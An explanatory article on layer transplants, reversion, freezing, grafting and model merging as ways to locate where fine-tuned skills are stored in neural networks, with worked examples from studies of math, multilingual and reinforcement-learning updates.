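# What swapping, merging and freezing layers shows about where neural networks store learned behaviors

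## How a layer experiment is supposed to locate a behavior

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights, usually trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, which might teach a skill, such as solving math problems, or a habit, such as refusing dangerous requests. The fine-tuned model normally differs from the pretrained one only in its weights, so whatever fine-tuning taught must be somewhere in that difference.

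Layer experiments are meant to find where a network stores a learned behavior. The network is a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and a researcher can copy some of them from one version of a model into another and test whether the behavior transfers. Copying four layers can transfer the behavior even if training did not store it in those four, for reasons that appear even in a toy network with two parts.

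### Layers and weight updates

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in order. Each layer has two modules. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about a noun several words back. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) module transforms the information at each position separately and holds most of the layer's weights.

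Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view of the transformer, in which the running vector at each position is the residual stream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer l as two additions, which in slightly different notation are:

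Aₗ = Zₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(Norm(Zₗ₋₁))

Zₗ = Aₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(Aₗ))

Here Zₗ is the residual stream after layer l, Aₗ is its state halfway through the layer, and Norm is a rescaling step. Because every layer works on the same stream, a layer from one model can replace the layer at the same position in another model with the same architecture. And because layers add to the stream, something visible in it at layer 20 may have entered at layer 5 and stayed there.

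The weight update, also called a task vector, is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. Anyone who has both models can compute it layer by layer, but the size of each layer's change does not seem to be a very good guide to where a behavior is stored. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) compared 29 combinations of model and behavior, and the layers with the biggest changes did not reliably predict the depth at which a behavior flipped in its tests. This is why researchers are interested in intervening on layers.

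### Building a hybrid

The donor is the model that supplies weights, the recipient is the model that receives them, and the result is a hybrid. For each layer l:

hybridₗ = (1 − λₗ) × recipientₗ + λₗ × donorₗ

The experimenter picks a mixing weight λₗ for each layer, usually between 0 and 1. Setting every λₗ to one half gives the plain average of the two models. Setting each λₗ to 0 or 1 gives a transplant, in which every layer comes whole from one model or the other. An experiment can also combine the two methods. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, combined the outer layers of a language-tuned model with the middle layers of a math-tuned one and averaged a few layers in between. Researchers can also swap parts of layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, swapped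 only the attention matrices in some hybrids and only the MLP matrices in others.

The formula rearranges to recipientₗ + λₗ × (donorₗ − recipientₗ). When the recipient is the pretrained model and the donor is its fine-tuned version, the term in parentheses is the weight update from fine-tuning, and λₗ scales it.

This would mostly fail between two arbitrary models. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained pairs of image classifiers and then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights, using the same λ for every layer. When both classifiers started from the same pretrained network, performance held up along the whole line. When both started from random weights, performance dropped in the middle, even if those starting weights were identical. The pretrained pair also ended up closer together, with a distance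 between their weights of 178 on a clip-art task, against 822 for the pair trained from scratch. The two models therefore seem to need a shared period of training. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports a related observation, that two models branching off from one partly trained model can almost always be joined by a straight line without a drop in performance.

Part of the explanation is that hidden units have no natural order. Song and Zheng (2026) make this argument in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Shuffling the units inside a layer, and their incoming and outgoing weights to match, leaves the network computing exactly the same function. A layer with n hidden units has n! such orderings. Two models trained from scratch will end up with unrelated orderings, so averaging their weights mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Models fine-tuned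 from the same pretrained model inherit its ordering, which *Model Merging* (2026) gives as part of the reason they combine so easily. Copying a whole layer into another model avoids the ordering problem inside that layer, because the units and their weights are copied together. But the copied layer still has to work with the recipient's residual stream, and nothing makes two separately trained models use the entries of that vector in the same way.

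The distance between two models' weights itself limits how much combining them can raise the loss (the error that training minimizes). Song and Zheng give a standard bound for averaging: if K is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves and d is the distance between the models, the averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most K × d² / 8. A transplant does not lie on the straight line between the models, but if the recipient is at a minimum of the loss, swapping layers raises its loss by at most K/2 times the squared distance that the swapped layers moved. These bounds are more useful for explaining why small updates produce hybrids that work well than for predicting whether a particular hybrid will work.

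The barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same base is the rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that this barrier grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models. Those models used LoRA, which confines the update to a small number of directions, so full fine-tuning might produce higher barriers.

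Some methods get around the ancestry rule. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) removed the barrier between two independently trained image classifiers by reordering the units of one to match the other. Stitching, which *Improving the Performance of Compressed Transformers with Post-Hoc Embedding Alignment* (2026) reviews, trains an extra layer to connect the bottom of one network to the top of another. Both methods add a fitting step that a strict transplant doesn't have.

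Even between closely related models, a transplant can fail for reasons unrelated to where a behavior is stored. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes copying layers into a model from slightly perturbed versions of itself. The transplants almost always failed when the activations (the vectors a network computes as it runs) had little in common at the point where the layers were joined. Transplanting layers 20 and 21 of 24 failed even when the activations matched almost perfectly, because layers that close to the output turn small mismatches into large changes. A hybrid model that produces gibberish is therefore no evidence of where a skill is stored, and careful experimenters check that the hybrid can still do ordinary tasks.

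### Four tests and a score

Take a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, and suppose the suspicion falls on layers 8 to 11.

A **transplant** copies layers 8 to 11 from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, with no further training, to test whether the update in those layers is enough to produce the behavior. **Reversion** starts from the fine-tuned model and sets layers 8 to 11 back to their pretrained values, to test whether that update is needed. The two are easy to confuse because transplanting layers 8 to 11 gives the same hybrid as reverting every other layer. But transplanting and reverting the same layers give very different hybrids. In a 32-layer model, transplanting layers 8 to 11 gives a hybrid with 4 fine-tuned layers, while reverting them gives one with 28. Each layer can come from either model, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. Transplanting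 and reverting each layer individually covers 64 of them.

**Freezing** happens during training. The researcher holds some layers fixed, such as layers 8 to 11, fine-tunes the rest, and checks whether the model still learns the behavior. If it does, training can produce the behavior without changing those layers. An ordinary run may still store the behavior there, since freezing them forced training to change other layers instead.

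**Ablation** disables layers, for instance by letting the residual stream skip past them, to test whether they matter at all. A large drop is hard to interpret as evidence about fine-tuning, because ablation removes both what the layers learned in pretraining and what fine-tuning changed. Early layers that do basic text processing, for example, could be essential to the behavior even if they learned nothing about it during fine-tuning.

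The usual score for a transplant is the recovery fraction, the share of the gap between recipient and donor that the hybrid closes:

recovery fraction = (hybrid score − recipient score) / (donor score − recipient score)

A fraction of 0 means the transplant had no effect, and 1 (or 100%) means the hybrid matches the donor. The fraction can fall outside this range, and it becomes unstable when the gap between the donor's and recipient's scores is small. For reversion, the natural counterpart is the share of that gap that the fine-tuned model loses.

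In *Copying Before Suppression*, for example, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) copied a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module, from a late checkpoint (the donor) into an early checkpoint (the recipient) of the same pretraining run. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The score is the model's raw output for the right name minus its raw output for the wrong one. In a model with 160 million weights, the early checkpoint scored −0.753, meaning its output was higher for the wrong name, and the late checkpoint, which was the finished model, scored +3.790. Copying the head raised the early checkpoint's score to +0.849. The recovery fraction is therefore (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3%.

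The result depends heavily on the choice of score. On the same hybrid, the share of prompts on which the right name beat the wrong one rose from 0.317 to 0.687. Since that share cannot exceed 1, the transplant closed at least 54% of the gap by this measure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of a similar problem in a related method. A yes-or-no score can attribute the whole effect to whichever component pushes the model over a threshold, so they prefer a continuous score for exploratory work.

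### Probing and activation patching

Two older methods examine a network's internal signals instead of its weights. In probing, a researcher records activations at some layer while the model processes many texts, then trains a small classifier to predict a property from those activations, such as whether a request is harmful or which of four answers is correct. If the classifier does well on new examples, the information is present at that layer. A classifier can sometimes succeed by memorizing, so researchers often retrain it on shuffled labels as a check. When Sharma and Trivedi did this with four-choice questions, the retrained classifiers were 23 to 28% accurate, about what guessing would give. Successful probing does not establish that the model uses the information.

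Activation patching tests an activation's role by replacing it while the model runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation, such as an MLP module's output at one layer, with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching also works in two directions. Patching activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behavior, and patching from a broken run into a working one tests whether they are necessary. Software such as *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, supports both.

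Patching can also copy activations between two models on the same prompt. Sharma and Trivedi point out that if the whole residual stream after layer l comes from the donor, at every position and for every new token, this is equivalent to a transplant, and the output is exactly that of a hybrid with donor layers 1 to l and recipient layers after that. In other cases, the two methods can give different results. A module may look important in patching because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers, so Sun and colleagues argue for moving weights to find where training stored something.

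### Two switches

A simplified model has two layers, each with a single switch. The behavior is a number computed from the two switches, a and b. The switches and the behavior are all 0 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model. Transplanting a layer turns its switch on in the base model, and reverting a layer turns its switch off in the tuned model.

Suppose the output is a × b. Transplanting either switch alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, so the recovery fraction is 0%. Reverting either one also gives 0, a loss of 100%. Now suppose the output is a + b − ab, which is 1 when at least one switch is on. Transplanting either switch recovers 100%, and reverting either one loses nothing because the other is still on. The table adds two simpler cases.

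| Output | Transplant a recovers | Transplant b recovers | Reverting a loses | Reverting b loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| a × b | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| a + b − ab | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| (a + b) / 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who only transplants layer a sees 100% in both the first row, where the behavior is in layer a alone, and the third, where layer b has a complete spare copy. A researcher who only reverts layer a cannot tell the first row from the second, where layer a is useless without layer b. Neither test alone can locate the behavior. The behavior is located in layer a only if that layer's update is both sufficient and necessary, which is true only in the first of the four cases.

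Heimersheim and Nanda use the same pair of cases, an AND gate and an OR gate, to explain why the two directions of activation patching give different results. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the sum, and prove in general that tests that break a behavior find every part of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate, while tests that restore it do the reverse. Both papers are about activations, but the same logic applies to weights. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe spares in real networks, backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

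Dahiya and Blondin also disabled the same head in the finished model by replacing its output with an average, so their numbers can serve as a rough illustration. In the 160-million-weight model, disabling the head removed 2.66 points, about 59% of the gap, although transplanting it had recovered only 35%. That leans toward the product. In a 410-million-weight model, transplanting recovered 68% and disabling removed about 46%, which looks more like partial redundancy. Disabling a head is not quite the same as reverting it, but the two should be close here because the head did very little in the early checkpoints.

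With more than two layers, testing each layer in both directions can still fail to detect any effect. For example, a 32-layer model might show a behavior only when at least 8 of its layers carry their updates, no matter which 8. Transplanting any single layer would then recover 0% of the behavior, and reverting any single layer would lose 0%, so only experiments on larger groups of layers would show an effect. Group experiments are harder to interpret, however, because the effects need not add up. In five of the six searches that Zong and colleagues ran, adding another transplanted block could make the score worse.

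Feeding a tuned model the base model's activations up to some layer can switch a behavior off, either because the update that matters lies in those early layers or because the later layers cannot overcome what they receive. Sharma and Trivedi, who warn that "inertia is not localization", tried to tell these apart by also running the opposite hybrid, with tuned layers first and base layers after. For some behaviors, the depth at which the behavior switched off in one hybrid was about the same as the depth at which it switched on in the other. For others, installing the behavior took many more tuned layers than the number of base layers needed to remove it.

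## Task skills in early rewinding, grafting and selective tuning experiments

Layer experiments began as a way to study why large networks generalize. These networks have enough weights to memorize their training data, yet they usually do well on new data, possibly because training leaves much of the network unused. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested this idea in image classifiers by resetting one trained layer at a time and measuring the test error without retraining. Later researchers used similar resets to look for particular skills, first in whole layers and then in individual weights.

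### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues reset layers in two ways. Re-initialization reverts a layer to the random values it had just before training, rather than to pretrained values. Re-randomization fills the layer with new random values from the same distribution.

In a small network with three hidden layers, trained to read handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values cut accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring the original random values from before training (re-initialization) was also very damaging for the first layer, but caused almost no loss for any other single layer. So no single upper layer had learned anything essential, but the network still needed that layer's original random values. Presumably the first layer had learned to produce signals that those values would turn into the right output. Zhang and colleagues called layers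 that survive re-initialization "ambient" (changed to "robust" in the 2022 journal version) and the rest "critical". How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict which kind it was.

The pattern depended on the network and the task. Wider networks had more robust upper layers, though the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are harder to classify than digits. In VGG, a plain stack of layers, the critical layers were near the input. In ResNets, the critical blocks were spread through the network. ResNets are closer to transformers because most of their blocks add their output to a running signal. The critical blocks tended to be the first in each stage, where the running signal changes shape and cannot pass through unchanged. Re-initializing one of the other blocks in a 152-layer ResNet raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74%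 on average. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the average error rose from 34.74% to 38.54%.

The 152-layer ResNet did badly when all its ambient blocks were reset at once, although about half could be reset together if they were chosen more carefully, for example by taking every other block. This resembles the spare-copy case from the previous section. But when Zhang and colleagues froze the same kind of blocks at their random values and trained the rest of the network from scratch, it reached 9.17% error on CIFAR-10. Training can do almost as well without changing those blocks, but a network trained in the ordinary way relies on some of the changes.

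Neyshabur and colleagues moved the test to fine-tuning. They took a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on chest X-rays, and rewound one layer at a time to its values before fine-tuning. The pattern was much like the earlier one, except that the final classification layer had become critical, which is hardly surprising when the task has new labels. They also used a graded measure of how critical a layer is:

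criticality = smallest value of α² × d² / σ²

Here d is the distance the layer moved during training, α is the fraction of that movement left in place, and σ is the amount of random noise added. Only combinations of α and σ that keep the loss under a set limit count. A layer scores low if it can return most of the way to its starting weights, or absorb a lot of noise, without hurting the model. Layers closer to the output were more critical, which fits the common view that early layers hold general features and late layers hold task-specific ones.

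The activations also fit that view. Their similarity before and after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 in the last stage. This is weaker evidence, though, because a late layer's activations can change when only its inputs have changed.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

A layer of a language model has millions of weights, and a skill might need only a few of them. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) therefore built hybrids by selecting individual weights instead of whole layers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Then they copied a tiny selection of the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model, a method they call grafting. A mask replaces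 the layer-by-layer λ in the earlier hybrid formula, with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for all the others.

To find the mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started with the 0.001% of weights that had moved most during fine-tuning. They then adjusted the mask, but not the weights, over 100 gradient steps to lower the model's loss on the task. The final mask covered at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. For masks this small, skipping the search and copying the weights that had moved most worked much worse.

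With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on all 12 tasks tested. With 64 examples per class, they kept only 93 or 94% on three of the 13 tasks. But keeping 95% of a score is easier than recovering 95% of what fine-tuning added. On QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model was 88.0% accurate and the grafted one 84.7%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so if the pretrained model did no better than that, the graft recovered (84.7 − 50) / (88.0 − 50), or 91%, of what fine-tuning added, which is still a large share for one weight in 10,000.

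Most of the grafted weights were in the middle layers, except on a news classification task. They were mainly the attention modules' value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP module, and the small normalization weights, which were spread evenly over the layers. When the researchers trained one model on eight tasks and searched for a mask for each, the masks overlapped very little, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones. Researchers have since used grafting to look for individual facts.

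The mask doesn't establish where the skill is stored. Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of 8,500 weights into the pretrained model, so it shows that these weights are enough, but the fine-tuned model might keep the skill if the same weights went back to their pretrained values. The search for the mask is also a small training run. It uses gradient steps to pick 8,500 weights out of 85 million, which can be done in about 2 to the power of 125,000 ways, and it looks for a set that does the task well, which need not be the set that the fine-tuned model relies on most. The other 99.99% of the update also affected the model's behavior. The fine-tuned model was badly overconfident on QNLI, with an average gap of 10.2 points between its confidence and its accuracy, and the graft, which left out that part of the update, cut the gap to 1.0.

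Whether a small graft existed also depended on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, they found no small graft that worked well unless they added a penalty on the total change in the weights. The two optimizers reached similar accuracy, so the same skill can be stored in a small set of weights or spread across many, depending on how the model learned it.

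Grafting also showed that training can put a skill in a place where it may not normally put it. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and they make up about 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights. Training only the biases gave 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as training all the weights. But copying the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model into the pretrained one did not transfer the skill.

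### Training one block of layers

That distinction matters for Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, who chose the location before training instead of searching for it afterward. They started with image classifiers that worked well on one kind of image, changed the images or labels, and fine-tuned a single block of layers on a small set of new examples while freezing the rest. The best block depended on what had changed:

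- When they corrupted the images, for example with noise or blur, training the first block worked best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the best single block reached 82.8% accuracy, against 79.9% for training the whole network.
- When the classes stayed the same but their contents changed, so that "vegetables" meant different vegetables, a middle block worked best (81.2% against 79.3% on one dataset).
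- When the link between features and labels changed, the last layer worked best. In one test they reversed the numbering of the ten classes, and the accuracies were 93.8% and 85.9%.

Which layer needs tuning can depend on whether the inputs or the correct outputs have changed. Suppose a two-layer network outputs v · relu(Bx), where x is the input, B and v are the weights of the first and second layers, and relu sets negative numbers to zero. If a corruption replaces x with Ax, and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly. Changing v may not help, because B may already have discarded the information needed. If instead the inputs stay the same and the sign of every correct output flips, replacing v with −v fixes the problem. But if all the numbers in v are positive, no change to B can produce the negative outputs now needed, because relu never returns a negative number.

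The best block to tune may be where the network stores the skill, or only where a repair is easiest. Lee and colleagues came close to testing this with an experiment in which they knew which block was damaged. They added noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 classifier, then trained one block at a time to repair the damage. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

| Block trained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
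|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When one of the three blocks was damaged, training that block worked best by a wide margin. But when the last layer was damaged, training block 3 restored performance just as well as training the last layer did. Someone who had tried only block 3 would have seen a complete recovery and might have concluded that the fault was there. Block 3 can apparently learn to produce features that suit the broken last layer, whereas the last layer cannot restore features that block 3 has scrambled. Selective tuning therefore finds where a change is easiest to make, which is sometimes also where the problem is, but a good result from training one block is not enough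 to show that the problem is in that block.

The advantage over training every layer also depends on having little data. With few examples, full fine-tuning can overfit and damage layers that already worked well, and Lee and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as they added examples. The advantage did extend to transformers. On satellite images, training a transformer's last three layers gave 44.9% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for training all of it.

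Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) found that training one layer of the part that generates the movements worked about as well as training the full model. That layer is therefore a convenient place to add the improvement, but full training may well have put it somewhere else.

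### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Many of today's reasoning models were trained this way. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage, counting training on pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning. This stage left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples.

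They then repeated two of the training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models did slightly better than those from the original runs. One scored 72.2% on a set of math problems, compared with 69.8% originally. Freezing individual weights in this way shows that training can work by updating only the rest.

The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread throughout the network. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and so did nearly every matrix, apart from the normalization weights, which hardly changed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Sparsity Curse* that the amount of change did not depend on a layer's depth, though the input embeddings and the output head changed less. Transplanting a few layers can therefore miss most of the changed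 weights, even when training changes only a small share of the network. For example, if training changes 20% of the weights in each of 32 layers, a transplant of four layers copies only an eighth of the changed weights.

The count of changed weights is also less reliable than it looks. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant digits, so rounding erases small enough changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, so a weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0004 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, that takes around 130 steps in the same direction, if each step is about as large as the learning rate.

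The share of weights reported as unchanged also depends on the counting rule. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001. When they recounted with a much stricter limit, the unchanged share in their most extreme model dropped from 96% to 72%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a rule that scales with the size of the weight and found 36 to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, far more than after supervised fine-tuning. For one math model, DeepScaleR, they found 53.8% unchanged, while Wu and colleagues, who used the fixed limit, found 77.4%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every version of a 14-billion-weight model, including the one trained by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% unchanged in a model of the same family and size, so either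 the models or the counting rules must have differed.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why so many weights stay unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues mainly credit training on text close to what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity of the updates largely disappeared, which suggests that many of the "unchanged" weights had been getting updates too small to store. The two explanations are compatible, since familiar text should produce smaller updates.

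Zhu and colleagues did find a pattern in which weights changed when they compared five models trained from the same starting point on different data, including math and code. In the layer they examined closely, the changed weights formed bands along the rows and columns of the matrices, and the bands recurred across the runs. For a typical matrix, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up 58% of those that changed in either, against about 44% expected by chance. This suggests that a map of changed weights may not show where a skill is stored. If math and code training change many of the same positions, the map mostly reflects the pretrained model. Two updates can also share positions and still differ. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of math models layer by layer and found that their updates pointed in almost unrelated directions.

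*Learning to Foresee* (2026) tests more directly which layers matter by inserting updates from reinforcement learning into one block of layers at a time. Updating the middle layers improved reasoning most. Updating the bottom and top layers helped less, even though reinforcement learning had made large changes there. Mukherjee and colleagues had concluded that recovering the trained behavior requires updating every layer, because the changed weights were spread evenly across layers. The newer result weakens that conclusion, since it shows that a layer can have its full share of changed weights and contribute little.

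Other methods point to later layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that freezing the late layers of a vision-language model during reinforcement learning removed the gains. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined activations during math training and also found the largest shifts in the late layers. Adding a small set of the affected features to the base model recovered around 80% of the improvement. These findings need not conflict with the result for middle layers, since the late layers may be amplifying what the middle ones added.

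## Mathematics and language in separate layers

Math training data is plentiful in English but scarce in languages such as Swahili and Telugu. One way around the shortage is to fine-tune one copy of a model on English math and another on general Swahili text, then combine layers from the two into a hybrid. The hybrid can work well only if some layers' updates in each model can be discarded without much harm, so these experiments also test which layers store what each model learned.

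### A math model with a language model's outer layers

Bandarkar and colleagues built such hybrids in 2024 and called the method layer swapping. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, either on English math word problems or on general instructions, with no math, in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They kept the three best math models and the three best models for each language, which gave nine pairs per language.

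The two kinds of training had changed different layers. In the language models, the biggest changes were in the attention modules of the first and last few layers. In the math models, the first 16 layers had hardly changed. Bandarkar and colleagues first tried reverting the smallest weight changes in the math models, but a model needed more than 70 to 80% of its weights updated to keep its improvement. Reverting whole layers worked much better. The math models did as well as before with their first five and last two layers back at their pretrained values. This is not very surprising for the first five layers, since training had hardly changed them.

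That left room for the hybrids to take up to five bottom layers and two top layers from the language model. Averaging a few layers where the two models' layers met made no significant difference, perhaps because the models had trained too briefly to diverge much.

The test was MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems translated into ten languages. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and the figure for the swap is an average over all nine pairs.

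| Language | Original model | Language model | Math model | Default swap | Best swap setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The swap succeeded most clearly in Swahili. Language training alone did not improve the math score, yet the language model's outer layers added 2.9 points to the math model, so the language training seems to help only in combination with math training. In Telugu, each kind of training added about 8 points alone, but the hybrid gained only 10.7, so the two improvements seem to overlap. In Japanese, the default swap lowered the math model's score by 4.2 points. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese models were too weak to contribute much. In Bengali, only the best setting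 beat the math model, and that setting was chosen by its test score, which biases the comparison in the hybrid's favor.

Swapping also had little advantage over training one model on both datasets. The jointly trained models averaged 32.1 in Swahili. The best default hybrid scored 36.4 and the best jointly trained model 32.8, but the hybrid was the best of nine and the jointly trained model the best of three.

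The English scores are better evidence about where the math update was stored. Math training raised English accuracy from 56.0 to 66.2, and the default hybrids with Swahili outer layers scored 64.7. The hybrids therefore kept 8.7 of the 10.2 points gained, or 85%, without the math model's outermost layers. Later work uses the same arrangement for other kinds of training, including safety training in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026).

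### Freezing layers or resetting them

Bandarkar and colleagues expected that freezing the outer layers during math training would work better than discarding those layers' updates afterward. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, using four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on English math, either freezing some of the weights or resetting the same weights after full training. The average English MGSM score was 78.4% before training and 80.1% after full training.

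| Weights kept at their original values | Frozen during training | Reset after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 8 and top 4 layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Bottom 6 and top 2 layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| All attention modules, plus the MLP modules of the bottom 6 and top 2 layers | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| All layers except the bottom 8 and top 4 | 78.2% | 78.9% |

The last row shows the reversed arrangement, which the first study did not include. Resetting the middle layers preserved only 0.5 of the 1.7 points gained (29%), while resetting the 12 outer layers preserved 82%, so the middle layers seem to hold most of the improvement. When the middle layers were frozen during training, there was no improvement, so the outer layers did not produce the gain on their own. They might have done so with longer training, since the models saw the data only once. The full gain was also less than two points.

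Resetting was as good as freezing in one row and better in the other three. This seems odd because the remaining layers had trained alongside updates that were later removed. Bandarkar and Peng suggest that the extra weights make it easier for training to find a good solution, even if the final changes to those weights are mostly noise or redundant. They compare this to pruning, where removing weights from a trained network works better than removing the same weights before training.

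The hybrids showed the same pattern. On math problems in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, the original models averaged 19.0%. Training on mixed math and language data gave 20.4%, as did swapping layers between partly frozen models. Swapping between fully trained models gave 21.5%. A fourth method trained a single model, alternating at every step between math examples, which changed only the middle layers, and language examples, which changed only the outer ones. It reached 21.0%, slightly less than swapping between fully trained models, even though its layers had been trained together.

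These differences were statistically significant but small, partly because all four models had already trained extensively on math. Bandarkar and Peng also generally reported the best of three ways of dividing the weights, while the mixed-data baseline had no such options to choose from.

### Moving English reasoning into other languages

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and open models mostly do this in English, even when the question is in French. Training them to reason in another language can lower their performance. In *ReasonXL* (2026), supervised fine-tuning cut science scores by 4 to 11 points in one model and 25 to 34 in another, though reinforcement learning later recovered most or all of the loss.

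Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, measured this gap under more equal conditions and then tried to remove it by transplanting layers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, on about 10 billion tokens in each of six languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili), producing a specialist for each language that reasons in that language. For each language other than English, they also trained a comparison model on questions and answers in that language but reasoning in English. On average over five benchmarks in math, science, general knowledge and code, the specialists for these five languages scored 1.9 to 3.5 points below the comparison models.

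Before building any hybrids, Lasbordes and colleagues compared the six specialists' weight updates layer by layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was low at both ends of the network, rose sharply between layers 9 and 13 (counting from 0), and stayed around 0.6 through layer 22. The updates were about equally large at every depth, so the pattern comes from their direction.

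A second measure, the share of the six updates that a single direction can account for, reached 65 to 74% in the same layers. This adds little to the first measure, because six updates of equal length with a similarity of 0.6 between every pair would give (1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6, or 67%.

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.6, replacing a French middle layer with the English one is a substantial change, nearly as large as the original update. The distance between two updates of equal length with cosine similarity c is √(2 − 2c) times that length, or 0.89 times when c = 0.6.

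To find which layers to transplant, they copied ten neighboring layers at a time from the English specialist into the French one, trying seven positions. Accuracy improved materially only when the transplant included middle layers, and layers 13 to 22 gave the best combination of higher accuracy and reasoning that stayed in French. The French specialist averaged 72.36, the hybrid 74.74 and the comparison model that reasons in English 75.04. The transplant therefore closed this share of the gap:

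(74.74 − 72.36) / (75.04 − 72.36) = 2.38 / 2.68 = 89%

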